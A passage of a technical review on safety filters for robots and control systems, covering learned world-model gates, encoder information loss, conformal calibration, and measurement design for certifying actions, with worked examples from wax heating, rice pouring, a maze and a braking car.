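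A more cautious threshold would not have solved the problem, because it would only have made the fallback take over earlier. On average, the colour-only filter already intervened when the wax was well below the limit, but its fallback then usually left the pan where it was.

The labels came from the infrared camera for all three filters, so wrong labels weren't the cause either. The colour-only model was trained with a correct yes-or-no label in each frame for whether the wax was too hot, but that was not enough for it to learn how lifting affects the temperature.

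### Measuring what an image reveals

Before building a filter, an engineer would like to know whether the sensors can support it. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the *mutual information* between an image X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Subtracting H(Y | X) from H(Y) and dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a score that is 0 when the image provides no information about safety and 1 when it fully determines the label.

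To estimate this score, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measured the probability it gave to the correct labels on new data. The result is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information. For the wax, colour images scored 0.221, infrared images 0.801 and both together 0.853. If half the states were unsafe, a score of 0.221 would mean that the classifier typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.58, little better than a coin toss, while 0.801 would correspond to about 0.87.

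Accuracy makes the difference between colour and infrared images look much smaller than the information score does. In the vehicle simulation, the classifier was right for 86% of colour images and 98% of infrared ones, while the information scores were 0.18 and 0.91. More than 70% of the simulated states were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right more than 70% of the time.

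The wax scores come from only 40 recorded runs, with four set aside for the final evaluation. They are also based on single images, whereas the world model receives a sequence. The pan's time on the plate is also evidence of its temperature. A conventional design could use this evidence by including temperature as a state variable and estimating it with a heating model. The learned model contains such a variable only if training happens to produce one.

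### Infrared images as training targets

The third filter in the wax table needs an infrared camera only during training. Its encoder receives only colour images, but its decoder is trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. This training can't add information to the colour images, and the encoder scored only 0.15, but the robot still lifted the pan in all 20 trials with this filter.

To choose the right fallback, the filter only has to rank the actions correctly, and lifting the pan is better than leaving it in place, whatever the temperature. A model that has to predict infrared images can learn this ranking from the recordings, even if it often misestimates the wax's starting temperature. Lifting is also viable whether the wax is cool or almost too hot, so the ambiguity bound does not rule out a reliable fallback.

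The right time to lift the pan does depend on its temperature. Leaving it on the plate for another few seconds is viable at 60 °C but not just below the limit. If these cases look the same in the images, no training target will let the gate decide correctly in both. The filter with the infrared camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.70, close to the limit of 0.75. The filter that had infrared only during training intervened at 0.52 on average, with almost three times the spread, so it often cut the heating short. Some of its lifts may also have come too late, because the lift rate measures only whether the fallback raised the pan.

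Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the extra targets improved the latent state or the predictions made from it. *PIGDreamer* (2025) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning under safety constraints. It trains one representation with information the robot won't have when deployed, and a second, based on ordinary observations, to match the first.

### Pouring rice

In the rice task, the fallback is to stop the arm. This is safe whether the bottle is full or empty, so the only difficulty is deciding which motions to admit.

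The generator is a *diffusion policy*, a neural network that produces a short sequence of motions by refining random noise. It proposes about one second of tilting at a time. The gate runs the proposal through the world model and takes the highest spill probability predicted at any point in the sequence. If that probability is below a threshold, the arm carries out the first half of the sequence and the generator proposes the next one. The gate has two versions, one with only a colour camera and one with a touch sensor as well.

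Without calibration, the colour-only gate underestimated the risk of spills, because its model gave low probabilities to many motions that caused them. Kim and colleagues therefore recorded 50 spills from full bottles and used conformal calibration to set each gate's threshold, aiming to let through at most 12% of spills. With 50 recordings, this puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest probability that the gate's model gave to a recorded spill. The threshold was 24% for the gate with touch but only 2% for the colour-only gate, which then had to block every motion with a predicted risk of 2% or more.

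They tested each gate on 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: tilted as if to pour | Empty bottle: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% | 82% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% | 40% |

Seven spills in 50 trials is close to the target of six, so calibration made both gates about equally safe. But the colour-only gate refused twice as many harmless pours.

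The models' average forecasting scores showed almost none of this. On recorded sequences, the colour-only model predicted the outcome correctly 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%. Most of those sequences were probably easy to judge. In the few sequences where the models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times in four.

### Applying the ambiguity bound

Tilting is viable when the bottle is empty but not when it is full, so the bound alpha + beta + delta ≥ 1 applies, where delta is the difference between the observations from full and empty bottles. For the colour-only gate, the error rates alpha and beta add up to 0.14 + 0.82 = 0.96, so delta must be at least 0.04. For the gate with touch, they add up to 0.14 + 0.40 = 0.54, so delta must be at least 0.46.

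These minimums are the differences between the pouring rates, 18% against 14% and 60% against 14%. A gate that ignored its sensors and admitted 14% of pours at random would have error rates of 0.14 and 0.86, which add up to one. The colour-only gate did hardly better.

Both figures are uncertain because there were only 50 trials for each combination. Combining the published confidence intervals gives a range of roughly 0.26 to 0.61 for the gate with touch. The range for the colour-only gate includes zero, so the trials don't show that its camera helped.

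The theorem compares the probability of the same event in both states, but the two pouring rates also measure slightly different events. A full bottle counted as poured if more than five grains of rice landed on the table, and an empty one if the arm tilted past 23 degrees, roughly the angle at which full bottles spilled. If some full bottles passed 23 degrees without spilling more than five grains, the minimum of 0.46 is too high.

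The figures also don't measure how much the camera images themselves differ. The encoder may discard information in the images, and according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. The 14% rate is also specific to one generator's proposals, so a new generator would need a new calibration.

### Calibration, worst-case planning and touch

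If colour images of full and empty bottles differ by only 0.04, calibration can't improve the colour-only gate much. Raising its threshold until it admitted 60% of pours from empty bottles would cause at least 56% of full ones to spill. With the touch sensor, the gate admitted the same share of pours from empty bottles, and only 14% of full ones spilled.

A filter that makes poor use of its sensors can sometimes be improved without adding new ones. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) had a filter plan for the worst plausible next latent state instead of the average one. In their main simulation, an arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. One test kept the physics fixed, so the uncertainty came only from what the cameras couldn't resolve and from errors in the learned model. With one generator, an ordinary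 latent filter failed in 39% of runs and completed the task in 60%, while the worst-case filter failed in 18% and completed it in 81%.

The set of plausible states has to be chosen carefully. When Seo and Bajcsy stopped excluding latent states unlike anything in the training data, the filter never failed in that test, but it never completed the task either. On a real robot arm, the filter with the exclusion in place reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

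This approach helps when some useful action is acceptable under every plausible outcome. A robot can tilt a block more carefully, but no motion that would empty a bottle is harmless if the bottle contains something. A worst-case filter that couldn't detect whether the bottle was full would have to refuse every pour.

Another approach makes the filter more cautious when its predictions prove wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and guards against a wider range of states as the errors grow. In simulation, a car drove into a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Earlier latent filters let it hit an obstacle, while the new one detected the growing errors and steered it away. The car's extra speed was visible in the images, but if wax heats faster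 than expected without changing its appearance, a colour-only filter has no prediction error to react to.

The robot can tell by touch whether the bottle is full because the contents affect the forces on the gripper before anything spills. *PanoTac* (2026) describes a sensor that detects sideways forces on a robot's fingertips. The robot first lifts the bottle, which is safe whether it is full or empty, and uses these forces to decide whether to pour from it or throw it away.

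## An obstacle that the learned representation drops

A touch sensor helps with an opaque bottle because no image shows what is inside. But a latent safety filter can also fail when the camera shows the danger clearly, because the encoder that compresses the image may omit the danger. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian simulate this situation.

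The generator steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. It plans with a latent world model and proposes five pushes at a time. In each episode, a block sits in one of the maze's seven free cells. The camera images show the block, but the other input gives only the ball's position and velocity. If the gate refuses a proposal, the ball brakes. A *hazard* is a proposal that makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or during the braking that follows. Because braking is the fallback, hazards are the nonviable actions.

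### Why a filter must treat some states alike

The *fiber* of a latent value is the set of all states that the encoder maps to it. If the encoder ignores the block, one fiber contains states with the same ball position and velocity but different block positions.

The filter computes its decision from the latent value and the proposed action, so for a given action it must make the same decision in every state of a fiber. If a push is safe in one of those states and hazardous in another, the filter is wrong in at least one of them, however good its classifier is. The fiber is then *contaminated* for that push.

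A wet road that looks dry causes the same difficulty, but a better encoder can't fix it, because the wet and dry roads produce the same image. Only another sensor can separate them. A better encoder is enough when two states produce different images but the same latent value.

Encoders can drop important information because their training may not reward keeping it. The maze's world model comes from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* by Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026). They proved that, in some linear systems, a model can learn to predict its next latent state perfectly while its encoder discards every unstable direction (one in which small errors grow). The stable directions can evolve independently of the unstable ones, so a model that encodes only the stable ones can still predict them without error. In a simulated cart-pole task, a standard feedback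 controller designed from such a model never balanced the pole in ten trials.

Their remedy is to train the model to reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them. With this, the controller succeeded in all ten trials. Exact reconstruction forces a linear encoder to keep every direction that the actions can influence within a set number of steps. But no push moves the block, so the remedy probably does little to make the encoder keep it. The world model in the maze experiment was trained this way and still dropped the block.

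### The margins a lossy encoder needs

A control barrier function on the latent state can still protect the physical machine if the designer adds a large enough safety margin. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculated the margin needed for errors in the latent model's predictions:

margin = steepness of the barrier × largest prediction error / r

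Here r is the rate in the usual barrier condition. In the example, two cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The barrier is based on the distance between them, so its steepness is 1. Effects missing from the model can push the controlled car at up to 1 unit per second. With r = 2, the margin is therefore 0.5, so the filter keeps the cars 5 units apart.

The encoder in this example discards where the cars are on the plane but keeps their relative position. All states that map to the same latent value therefore have the same distance between the cars, so the discarded information does not affect safety. To cover cases where it does, Lutkus and colleagues exclude every latent value that even one unsafe state maps to. This is safe, but a poor encoder may leave no latent value that the filter can accept.

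Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculated a second margin for the information that the encoder discards. They choose a reference state in each fiber. The *fiber defect* is the largest amount by which the true safety margin at another reachable state in the fiber can fall below its value at the reference state. If the latent barrier never overstates safety at the reference states, then

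true safety margin ≥ latent barrier − fiber defect

The designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that it still satisfies the barrier condition.

Sometimes no finite margin is enough. Suppose a cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to either side, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. In a frictionless model, the cart's position and speed don't affect the pole, so the latent model can predict the pole's motion perfectly. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole motion but different cart positions and speeds. One cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 seconds. Both runs produced identical latent values and commands, so no monitor that receives only those could tell the runs apart. If the hidden quantity settles by itself, the defect can stay finite and a margin can cover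 it.

They also trained 60 small encoders on the cart-pole task, half of them with an extra objective that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The average prediction error was slightly larger with this objective, at 1.29 against 0.96, so it could not be used to tell which encoders were better for safety. The median estimated fiber defect fell from 0.803 to 0.032, or from about 1.6 m of cart position to 6 cm. After both margins were subtracted, the bound could still cover a region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra objective, but for none of the 29 usable plain encoders. Nearly all 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the difference was in what an engineer could hope to certify. The estimates came from sampled runs and were not certificates themselves.

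Ordinary uncertainty about the state needs separate treatment. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) passes a whole set of possible states through the encoder and uses the worst resulting latent value. With this method, a simulated drone carrying a hanging load got through a gate without a collision in five out of five runs, compared with one out of five when the filter used a single estimate. The latent model's error was still too large for a formal guarantee. Better sensors would shrink the set of possible states but not a fiber, which is determined by the encoder.

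### Overlap

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety, but engineers often have only a log of actions labelled safe or hazardous. If they score these labels as one and zero, a single contaminated fiber gives a defect of one, so a slightly flawed encoder can have the same defect as a useless one. A log also rarely contains two images with exactly the same latent value.

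Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latent values and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe logged transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard, the overlap is the smallest share of safe logged transitions it can refuse.

To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least one, and it then refuses all the safe transitions in those cells as well. The share it refuses is therefore at least

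overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

A filter that refuses exactly those cells accepts no logged hazard and refuses exactly this share, so the minimum is achievable.

Suppose one cell has 50 safe transitions and no hazards, another has 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third has 20 safe transitions and ten hazards. The overlap is 50%, because 50 of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard. The single hazard in the second cell accounts for 30 percentage points of the overlap, while the ten in the third account for 20.

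Overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It would be one if a single cell contained the whole log and zero if every transition had its own cell, so the measure is useful only for comparing encoders whose cells are the same size.

### Three encoders with the same risk target

The maze experiment compares three ways of using the safety labels:

- The *planner encoder* is trained without them. A classifier then learns the labels from its latent values.
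- The *joint encoder* is trained on the world model's usual objectives and on predicting the labels.
- The *separate encoder* is trained for the gate alone, while the planner keeps its original encoder. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, examined how well existing vision networks work as a basis for such filters.

The data came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes, in which about one transition in six was a hazard. Each gate used the same type of small classifier. Conformal calibration on 598 held-out hazards set each gate's threshold so that the gate would accept at most 2% of hazards on average.

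| Encoder | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Joint | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three gates met the target within sampling error, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Its overlap was also much lower, even when the experimenters doubled or halved the number of latent groups.

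The overlap didn't predict the refusal rates themselves. The planner encoder's gate refused 30% of safe actions, not 96%, because its classifier can make different decisions within a cell and may accept a few hazards. The refusal rates also depend on how easily a small classifier can use its input. Given the full state, including the block's position, the classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder.

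The experimenters then ran the planner behind each gate in 150 new episodes. They counted contacts in all 150, but calculated the shares of runs that reached the goal or stopped short from only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.

| Gate | Goal reached | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
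| Planner encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint encoder | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a gate and had far fewer collisions. But 7% of episodes still ended in a collision, compared with about 4% with the planner encoder and 1% with the joint one. The other two gates often stopped the ball altogether, which also kept it from hitting anything. The gates differ in block contacts by only a few episodes, which is too few to rank them.

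The experiment doesn't show that separation alone caused the improvement. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and an extra training target, the time needed to brake. In the planner runs, the separate encoder's gate used a classifier trained together with the encoder. The planner and joint encoders were each trained only once, so another training run might give somewhat different results.

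### Six hundred paired scenes

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian made 600 pairs of scenes to test directly whether each encoder kept information about the block. The scenes in each pair had the same ball position, velocity and proposed action. They differed only in the block's position, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

The planner encoder's gate made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of 116. Its error rates were therefore

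- alpha = 116/600 = 0.193, the share of hazards it accepted
- beta = 484/600 = 0.807, the share of safe actions it refused.

The share of these hazards that the gate accepts and the share of matching safe actions that it refuses add up to exactly one, as the ambiguity bound of Wan and colleagues requires when delta is zero. A different threshold would move some pairs from one group to the other without changing the sum. To accept only 2% of these hazards, the gate would have to refuse 98% of the matching safe actions.

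The block is visible in both images, so this limit doesn't come from the camera. The latent values within a pair did differ, but typically by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different hazard scenes. The classifier's scores differed by at most 0.00016, too little to change any decision.

With the joint encoder, the gate decided both scenes correctly in 10% of pairs, so alpha and beta added up to at least 0.90. With the separate encoder, it decided both correctly in 86% of pairs, so the sum was between 0.14 and 0.28.

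### When an average hides a concentrated risk

The planner encoder's gate accepted 15.3% of block hazards but still met its 2% target overall, because most hazards involved walls. The block can have caused at most about one hazard in eight, or the overall rate would have exceeded 2%. The walls never move, so a classifier can recognise most wall hazards from the ball's position and velocity. Its few errors on walls kept the overall rate low despite its many errors on the block. An engineer who checked only that rate would have no reason to prefer the separate encoder, whose gate accepted 2.9% of block hazards.

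The same problem occurs in surgery. During a gallbladder removal, surgeons should have a clear view that identifies the anatomy before they clip anything. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that confirms this view from video, with a threshold meant to limit false confirmations to 10% on average. In 39 test videos, two of three experts judged the view insufficient and one accepted it. The software confirmed eight of these disputed videos, or 21%. With a separate limit for disputed cases, it confirmed only two, but the share of sufficient views it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

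Calibration can protect particular groups if the designer names them in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes methods for making an error limit hold within each chosen group. A 2% limit for block hazards would require at least 49 examples of them in the calibration data. Protecting every individual case in this way is impossible without further assumptions, according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), so the designer has to think of the relevant groups. In the maze, the experimenters could easily identify block hazards as a group because they had placed the block themselves.

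With the planner encoder, a separate limit would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the gate would have to refuse nearly every action whose safety depends on where the block is. With the separate encoder, the threshold would need only a modest change.

### Random pushes and planned pushes

The experimenters calibrated the gates on random pushes, but in operation a planner chooses the pushes. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studies this mismatch for world models, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance for it each time the controller changes. The maze experiment had no such allowance, so its target was not guaranteed to hold for the pushes the planner proposed. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave adding one to future work, along with tests on hardware and on other world models.

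The target also applies to each hazard separately, not to the whole admission set. The planner encoder's gate accepted both scenes in 116 pairs. In those pairs, a generator searching for a hazard that the gate accepts would only have to propose the same push when the block was in the way.

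## Choosing measurements so that more actions can be certified

The pouring and maze experiments compared sensors and encoders that someone had already chosen. An engineer with a new machine has to choose them first, and can usually take only a limited number of measurements. Wan and colleagues prove that when a gate narrows down the set of possible states, its common admissible set never shrinks and may grow, so good measurements can let the gate admit more actions. They address which measurements to take in a companion paper, also from September 2026. That paper is also the source of the exact condition for Gaussian sensors mentioned earlier in the discussion of states that look alike.

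*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of well-placed sensors. A robot starts at random in one of eight cells of a 3 × 3 grid and has to reach the ninth, in a corner. It knows its position only in cells that have a sensor. With a sensor in every cell, it needs 2.25 steps on average. The average is the same with only two sensors, if they are in the other two cells of the goal's column. The robot moves sideways until it reaches the goal or a sensor shows that it is in the goal's column, then turns towards the goal. It makes the same move from each of the other six cells, so sensors there would add nothing.

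This problem is undecidable in general, but algorithms exist for robots that react only to their current observation. The companion paper covers continuous states, where the statistical theory of experiments helps.

### The information matrix

Suppose the braking car is travelling at about 10 m/s on a road known to be wet, and the generator proposes to coast for half a second. At exactly 10 m/s, coasting and then braking to a stop takes 25 m. But the distance and speed readings are now both noisy, with typical errors of 1 m and 0.13 m/s. An extra metre of distance adds a metre to the safety margin, while an extra 1 m/s of speed removes about 4.5 m, because the car travels further both while coasting and while braking.

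Measuring distance and speed in units of their sensors' typical errors makes them comparable. One unit of distance then changes the margin by 1 m, and one unit of speed changes it by about 0.58 m. The *constraint normal*, c, is the direction in state space along which the margin changes fastest. For the car, c is (1, 0.58), with lower speed counted as positive, and it lies 30 degrees from the distance axis. The companion paper works through an abstract example with the same angle.

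A *design* is the share of the measurements that goes to each sensor. The *information matrix* M, in the form that Sagnol (2009) gives in *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming*, adds up what the sensors measure, weighted by these shares:

M = Σ wᵢ · hᵢhᵢᵀ

Here wᵢ is the share of sensor i and hᵢ is the direction it measures. For the car, M has the distance share w and the speed share 1 − w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If two states differ by d, N measurements separate them by √(N · dᵀMd) standard deviations of the noise.

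### Telling two states apart is not enough

Suppose the car is either 26 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, where coasting is viable, or 24 m away at 10.15 m/s, where it is not. To tell these states apart with an error rate of 5% each way, the gate needs a separation of 3.29 standard deviations. Three distance readings are enough, while speed readings alone would take nine. The states differ almost exactly along the constraint normal, and the information in that direction,

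cᵀMc = w + 0.33(1 − w),

is largest when w is 1. So the best design for discrimination puts all its effort on the distance sensor.

But the car might also be 26 m away and travelling at 10.5 m/s. Coasting would then need 27.3 m. This state produces the same distance readings as the safe one, so a gate that measures only distance can never rule it out and can never certify coasting. (A speed limiter that held the car to 10 m/s would rule it out in advance, and distance readings would then be enough.)

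Discrimination works if the design measures any part of the constraint normal, but certification requires the whole normal to lie in the range of M, which is the set of directions the design measures. Sagnol gives the same condition for estimating a weighted sum of unknowns, where an unbiased linear estimate exists only if the vector of weights lies in that range.

Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, schedule a limited number of sensor queries so that a monitor can predict with as little uncertainty as possible whether the system will fail in the next few steps. This goal differs from certifying more actions, because the monitor has no uncertainty left whether it is certain of failure or of safety. A schedule that is ideal for raising alarms may therefore not let a gate admit more actions.

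### Certified slack

The *slack* of a constraint is the margin at the estimated state. If the estimates are 26 m and 10 m/s, coasting has a slack of 1 m. The gate must subtract from this slack the largest reduction that an estimation error could cause.

After N measurements, the true state lies, with 95% probability, in an ellipse around the estimate. The ellipse contains every error d with N · dᵀMd ≤ q, where q is 5.99 for two unknowns and 22.36 for thirteen. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the change in the margin satisfies

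cᵀd ≤ √(cᵀM⁻¹c) · √(dᵀMd) ≤ √(q · cᵀM⁻¹c / N)

and some error in the ellipse reaches this limit. The *certified slack* is what remains:

certified slack = slack − √(q · cᵀM⁻¹c / N)

The gate certifies an action if the certified slack is at least zero for every one of its constraints. If c is not in the range of M, the deduction is infinite. Otherwise, halving the deduction takes four times as many measurements.

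The ellipse covers all the unknowns at once, so it is wider than a single constraint requires. In return, the gate can check any number of actions against the same ellipse without raising the 5% risk.

For the car,

cᵀM⁻¹c = 1/w + 0.33/(1 − w)

which is smallest when the shares are in the ratio 1 to 0.58. That gives distance a weight of 0.634 and speed 0.366. The table shows how many readings different designs need, ignoring the fact that readings come in whole numbers.

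| Share of readings on distance | To tell the two states apart | To certify coasting at 26 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | Never |
| 99% | 2.7 | 206 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 27 |
| 63.4% | 3.6 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 16.0 |

The second row shows that a few speed readings make certification possible, though still demanding. The last two rows show that finding the exact optimum matters little once both sensors have a reasonable share of the measurements.

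With a single constraint, this is a classical problem called c-optimal design, which Gustav Elfving solved geometrically in 1952. For the car, his method uses a diamond with corners one unit from the centre along each axis. The line from the centre along c crosses the diamond's edge at (0.634, 0.366), and these coordinates are the best shares.

In the classical theory, too, it is possible to maximise the wrong quantity. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, note that minimising the average variance of the estimates is not equivalent to maximising the total information (the sum of the diagonal entries of the information matrix). Extra information about one unknown raises the total, but it can't make up for the high variance that comes from having almost no information about another.

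The best shares also depend on what the engineer is trying to find out. *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality* (Gössler, Hofer and Goessler, 2026) studies a method in which chemists add known amounts of a substance to a sample to find its original concentration. The most precise plan uses only two levels, one of them with nothing added. The best split of measurements between the two can be far from equal, but calculating it exactly requires the concentration the chemist is trying to find. Similarly, the best split for the car depends on a speed that the designer doesn't know in advance. At 20 m/s, each extra 1 m/s reduces the margin by 8.5 m instead of 4.5 m, so the best share for distance falls from 63% to 48%. The designer therefore has to plan for an expected speed or accept a compromise.

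### When several constraints compete

Most actions have more than one constraint, and a gate should be able to certify more than one action. The measurement design chosen in the companion paper maximizes the smallest certified slack.

Suppose a valve may open only if temperature and pressure both stay below their limits, and each has its own sensor. The slack, in units of the sensors' typical errors, is 0.6 for temperature and 1.0 for pressure. There is time for 67 measurements. Using them all on one sensor would reduce the deduction for its quantity to 0.3. An equal split makes both deductions 0.42, which leaves a certified slack of 0.18 for temperature and 0.58 for pressure. Giving the temperature sensor 83% of the measurements leaves 0.27 for both. A larger share would make pressure the limiting quantity.

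The paper's main theorem generalises this. In the best design, all the constraints that limit the result have the same certified slack. This design also minimises a weighted sum of the variances of their margins. Other things being equal, a constraint has more weight the closer its slack is to the common certified level, so measurement effort shifts towards those constraints. Every sensor in use reduces the weighted sum at the same rate, and no unused sensor would reduce it faster, so an engineer can check whether a proposed design is optimal without repeating the search.

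The mathematics of such conditions is old, and the paper claims no new design theory. Its contribution is to derive the weights from the actions the gate is meant to admit. In ordinary experimental design, the experimenter chooses which estimates matter, and no constraint has slack that can be exhausted.

As measurements accumulate, actions become certifiable one after another. The measurement design can change their order, so an operator who needs a particular action early can plan the measurements to certify it sooner.

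An engineer who doesn't yet know the constraints can use a *D-optimal* design, which minimises the volume of the confidence region. The companion paper proves that this design needs at most r times as many measurements as the best design for any one constraint, where r is the number of unknowns. For the car, the D-optimal design is the equal split. It needs 16.0 readings, compared with 14.9 for the best design, and is well below the bound of 30.

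### A machine with thirteen unknowns

The companion paper tests the theory on a simulated interface between machine parts. Thirteen numbers describe the gap between the parts. One is the gap's average width, and the other twelve form six pairs that describe progressively finer variations around a circle. The finer a variation is, the less of it reaches the sensors. The available measurements include a full scan around the circle and a slope sensor, which measures how quickly the width changes with angle. The gate has to decide whether to admit each of six actions, such as restarting the machine while it is hot.

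The first design was best for detecting violations of four constraints on how the gap varies around the circle. It used only the slope sensor, whose reading doesn't depend on the gap's average width. A hot restart, however, depends on the clearance at one critical point, and that clearance includes the average width.

With slope readings alone, 8.3 measurements are enough to test the clearance constraint, which means distinguishing two states that differ by one unit along its normal. But no number of slope readings can certify the restart, because the whole gap could still be too narrow. The design for certification moved 0.23% of the effort to full scans, and the restart became certifiable after 127 measurements. The theory treats shares as continuous to make the optimisation easier, but this share is only about 0.3 of a scan, so an actual plan would need at least one whole scan.

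To test whether this failure is specific to one set of sensors, the study formed all 35 possible sets of three constraints from seven types, found the best design for testing each set, and checked whether that design could also certify. It repeated this with different sensors. The table gives the share of the 35 sets in which at least one constraint had the stated problem.

| Sensors | Impossible to certify | Over ten times as costly to certify as to test |
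|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 60% |
| Original, each with 0.1% of a full scan added | 0% | 60% |
| Original without the slope sensor | 0% | 89% |

Adding a trace of a full scan made every constraint certifiable in principle, but certification was very demanding just as often as before. Removing the slope sensor also eliminated the cases where certification was impossible, but it made the very demanding cases more common. For every sensor set studied, between 60% and 100% of the three-constraint sets included a constraint that was over ten times as demanding to certify as to test.

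The threshold of ten sounds more demanding than it is. For a normal of length one, the ratio of the two costs is

q / (3.29² · slack²) × (cᵀMc)(cᵀM⁻¹c)

With thirteen unknowns and the study's slack of 0.8, the first factor is 3.2. Certification would therefore be over three times as demanding as testing even if the sensors measured every direction equally well. Uneven measurement determines the second factor, which only has to reach three for the product to pass the threshold.

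The second factor can be much larger than that. In another calculation, the study used a D-optimal design and a constraint that depended equally on a coarse variation, which the sensors measured well, and a fine one, which they barely measured. Testing this constraint took 7.7 measurements, while certifying it took 20,428. The ratio was smaller for a constraint that depended only on the fine variation, because that constraint was also hard to test.

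With 400 measurements, the best design for all six actions used only two kinds of measurement. Only two of the 15 combinations of action and constraint limited the result. One had a slack of 0.70 and the other 0.60, and the design left both with a certified slack of 0.32.

These percentages are weak evidence about real machines, because the constraints and their slacks are illustrative and don't come from any machine's qualification records. The results also depended on how the sensors lined up with the constraints. In the original set, the best design for testing any single constraint could always certify it too. After random rotations of all the sensors' directions, which didn't change how much each sensor measured, this was no longer true for 43%, 57% or 86% of the single constraints, depending on the rotation.

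### Curved constraints and real readings

The formula for certified slack assumes Gaussian noise and a margin that changes linearly throughout the confidence region. Suppose a shaft must stay near the centre of a hole, no sensor measures its sideways position, and the estimate puts it at the centre. A small movement to either side hardly changes the margin, so the constraint normal is zero there and the formula deducts nothing, even though the shaft could be touching the wall. If something else limits how far the shaft can be from the centre, the designer can add an allowance for the margin's curvature. This allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the main deduction.

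The 5% risk is also far too high for a gate that makes thousands of decisions. With thirteen unknowns, lowering alpha to the level the car needed for an hour's driving, about 1.4 in a million, would raise q from 22 to about 53, so every certification would take more than twice as many measurements.

Another reading can make the gate reject an action it previously admitted. Before any measurement, the designer can calculate the certified slack only for an assumed estimate, and for that estimate more information always increases the slack. Real readings also change the estimate. Suppose the car has taken ten distance readings and six speed readings, giving estimates of 26 m and 10 m/s. The deduction is 97 cm, so coasting passes with 3 cm to spare. If the next distance reading is 1 m below the average, an ordinary error for this sensor, the estimated distance falls by 9 cm but the deduction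 falls by only 3 cm, so the gate no longer admits coasting.

More information can therefore lead a gate to certify fewer actions, even on average over the possible readings. A gate can prevent this by keeping only the states that lie in both the old confidence region and the new one. The 95% confidence level must then hold for all the regions together, as in a time-uniform confidence tube, and this makes each region larger before any intersection.

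Another response is to plan for the readings a measurement might return. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) judge an experiment by the loss from the decision that follows it, averaged over the experiment's possible results. They also prove that when the constraints depend on only some directions in the space of unknowns, reducing uncertainty in the other directions does not improve the decision. But their method allows some risk under an estimated probability distribution. Even its strictest versions require the constraints to hold only with a chosen probability or on average over the worst cases, whereas the certified slack covers every state in the confidence region.

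## Making the assumptions hold in aircraft and software agents

Wan and colleagues' bound for a whole run depends on a certified fallback and a gate that the generator can't bypass, and better measurements can't supply either. Military aviation has had a gate in service since 2014 and has written criteria for judging new ones. Proposals for AI agents that act through software tools are much newer, and most are still only designs.

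### A gate that pilots can switch off

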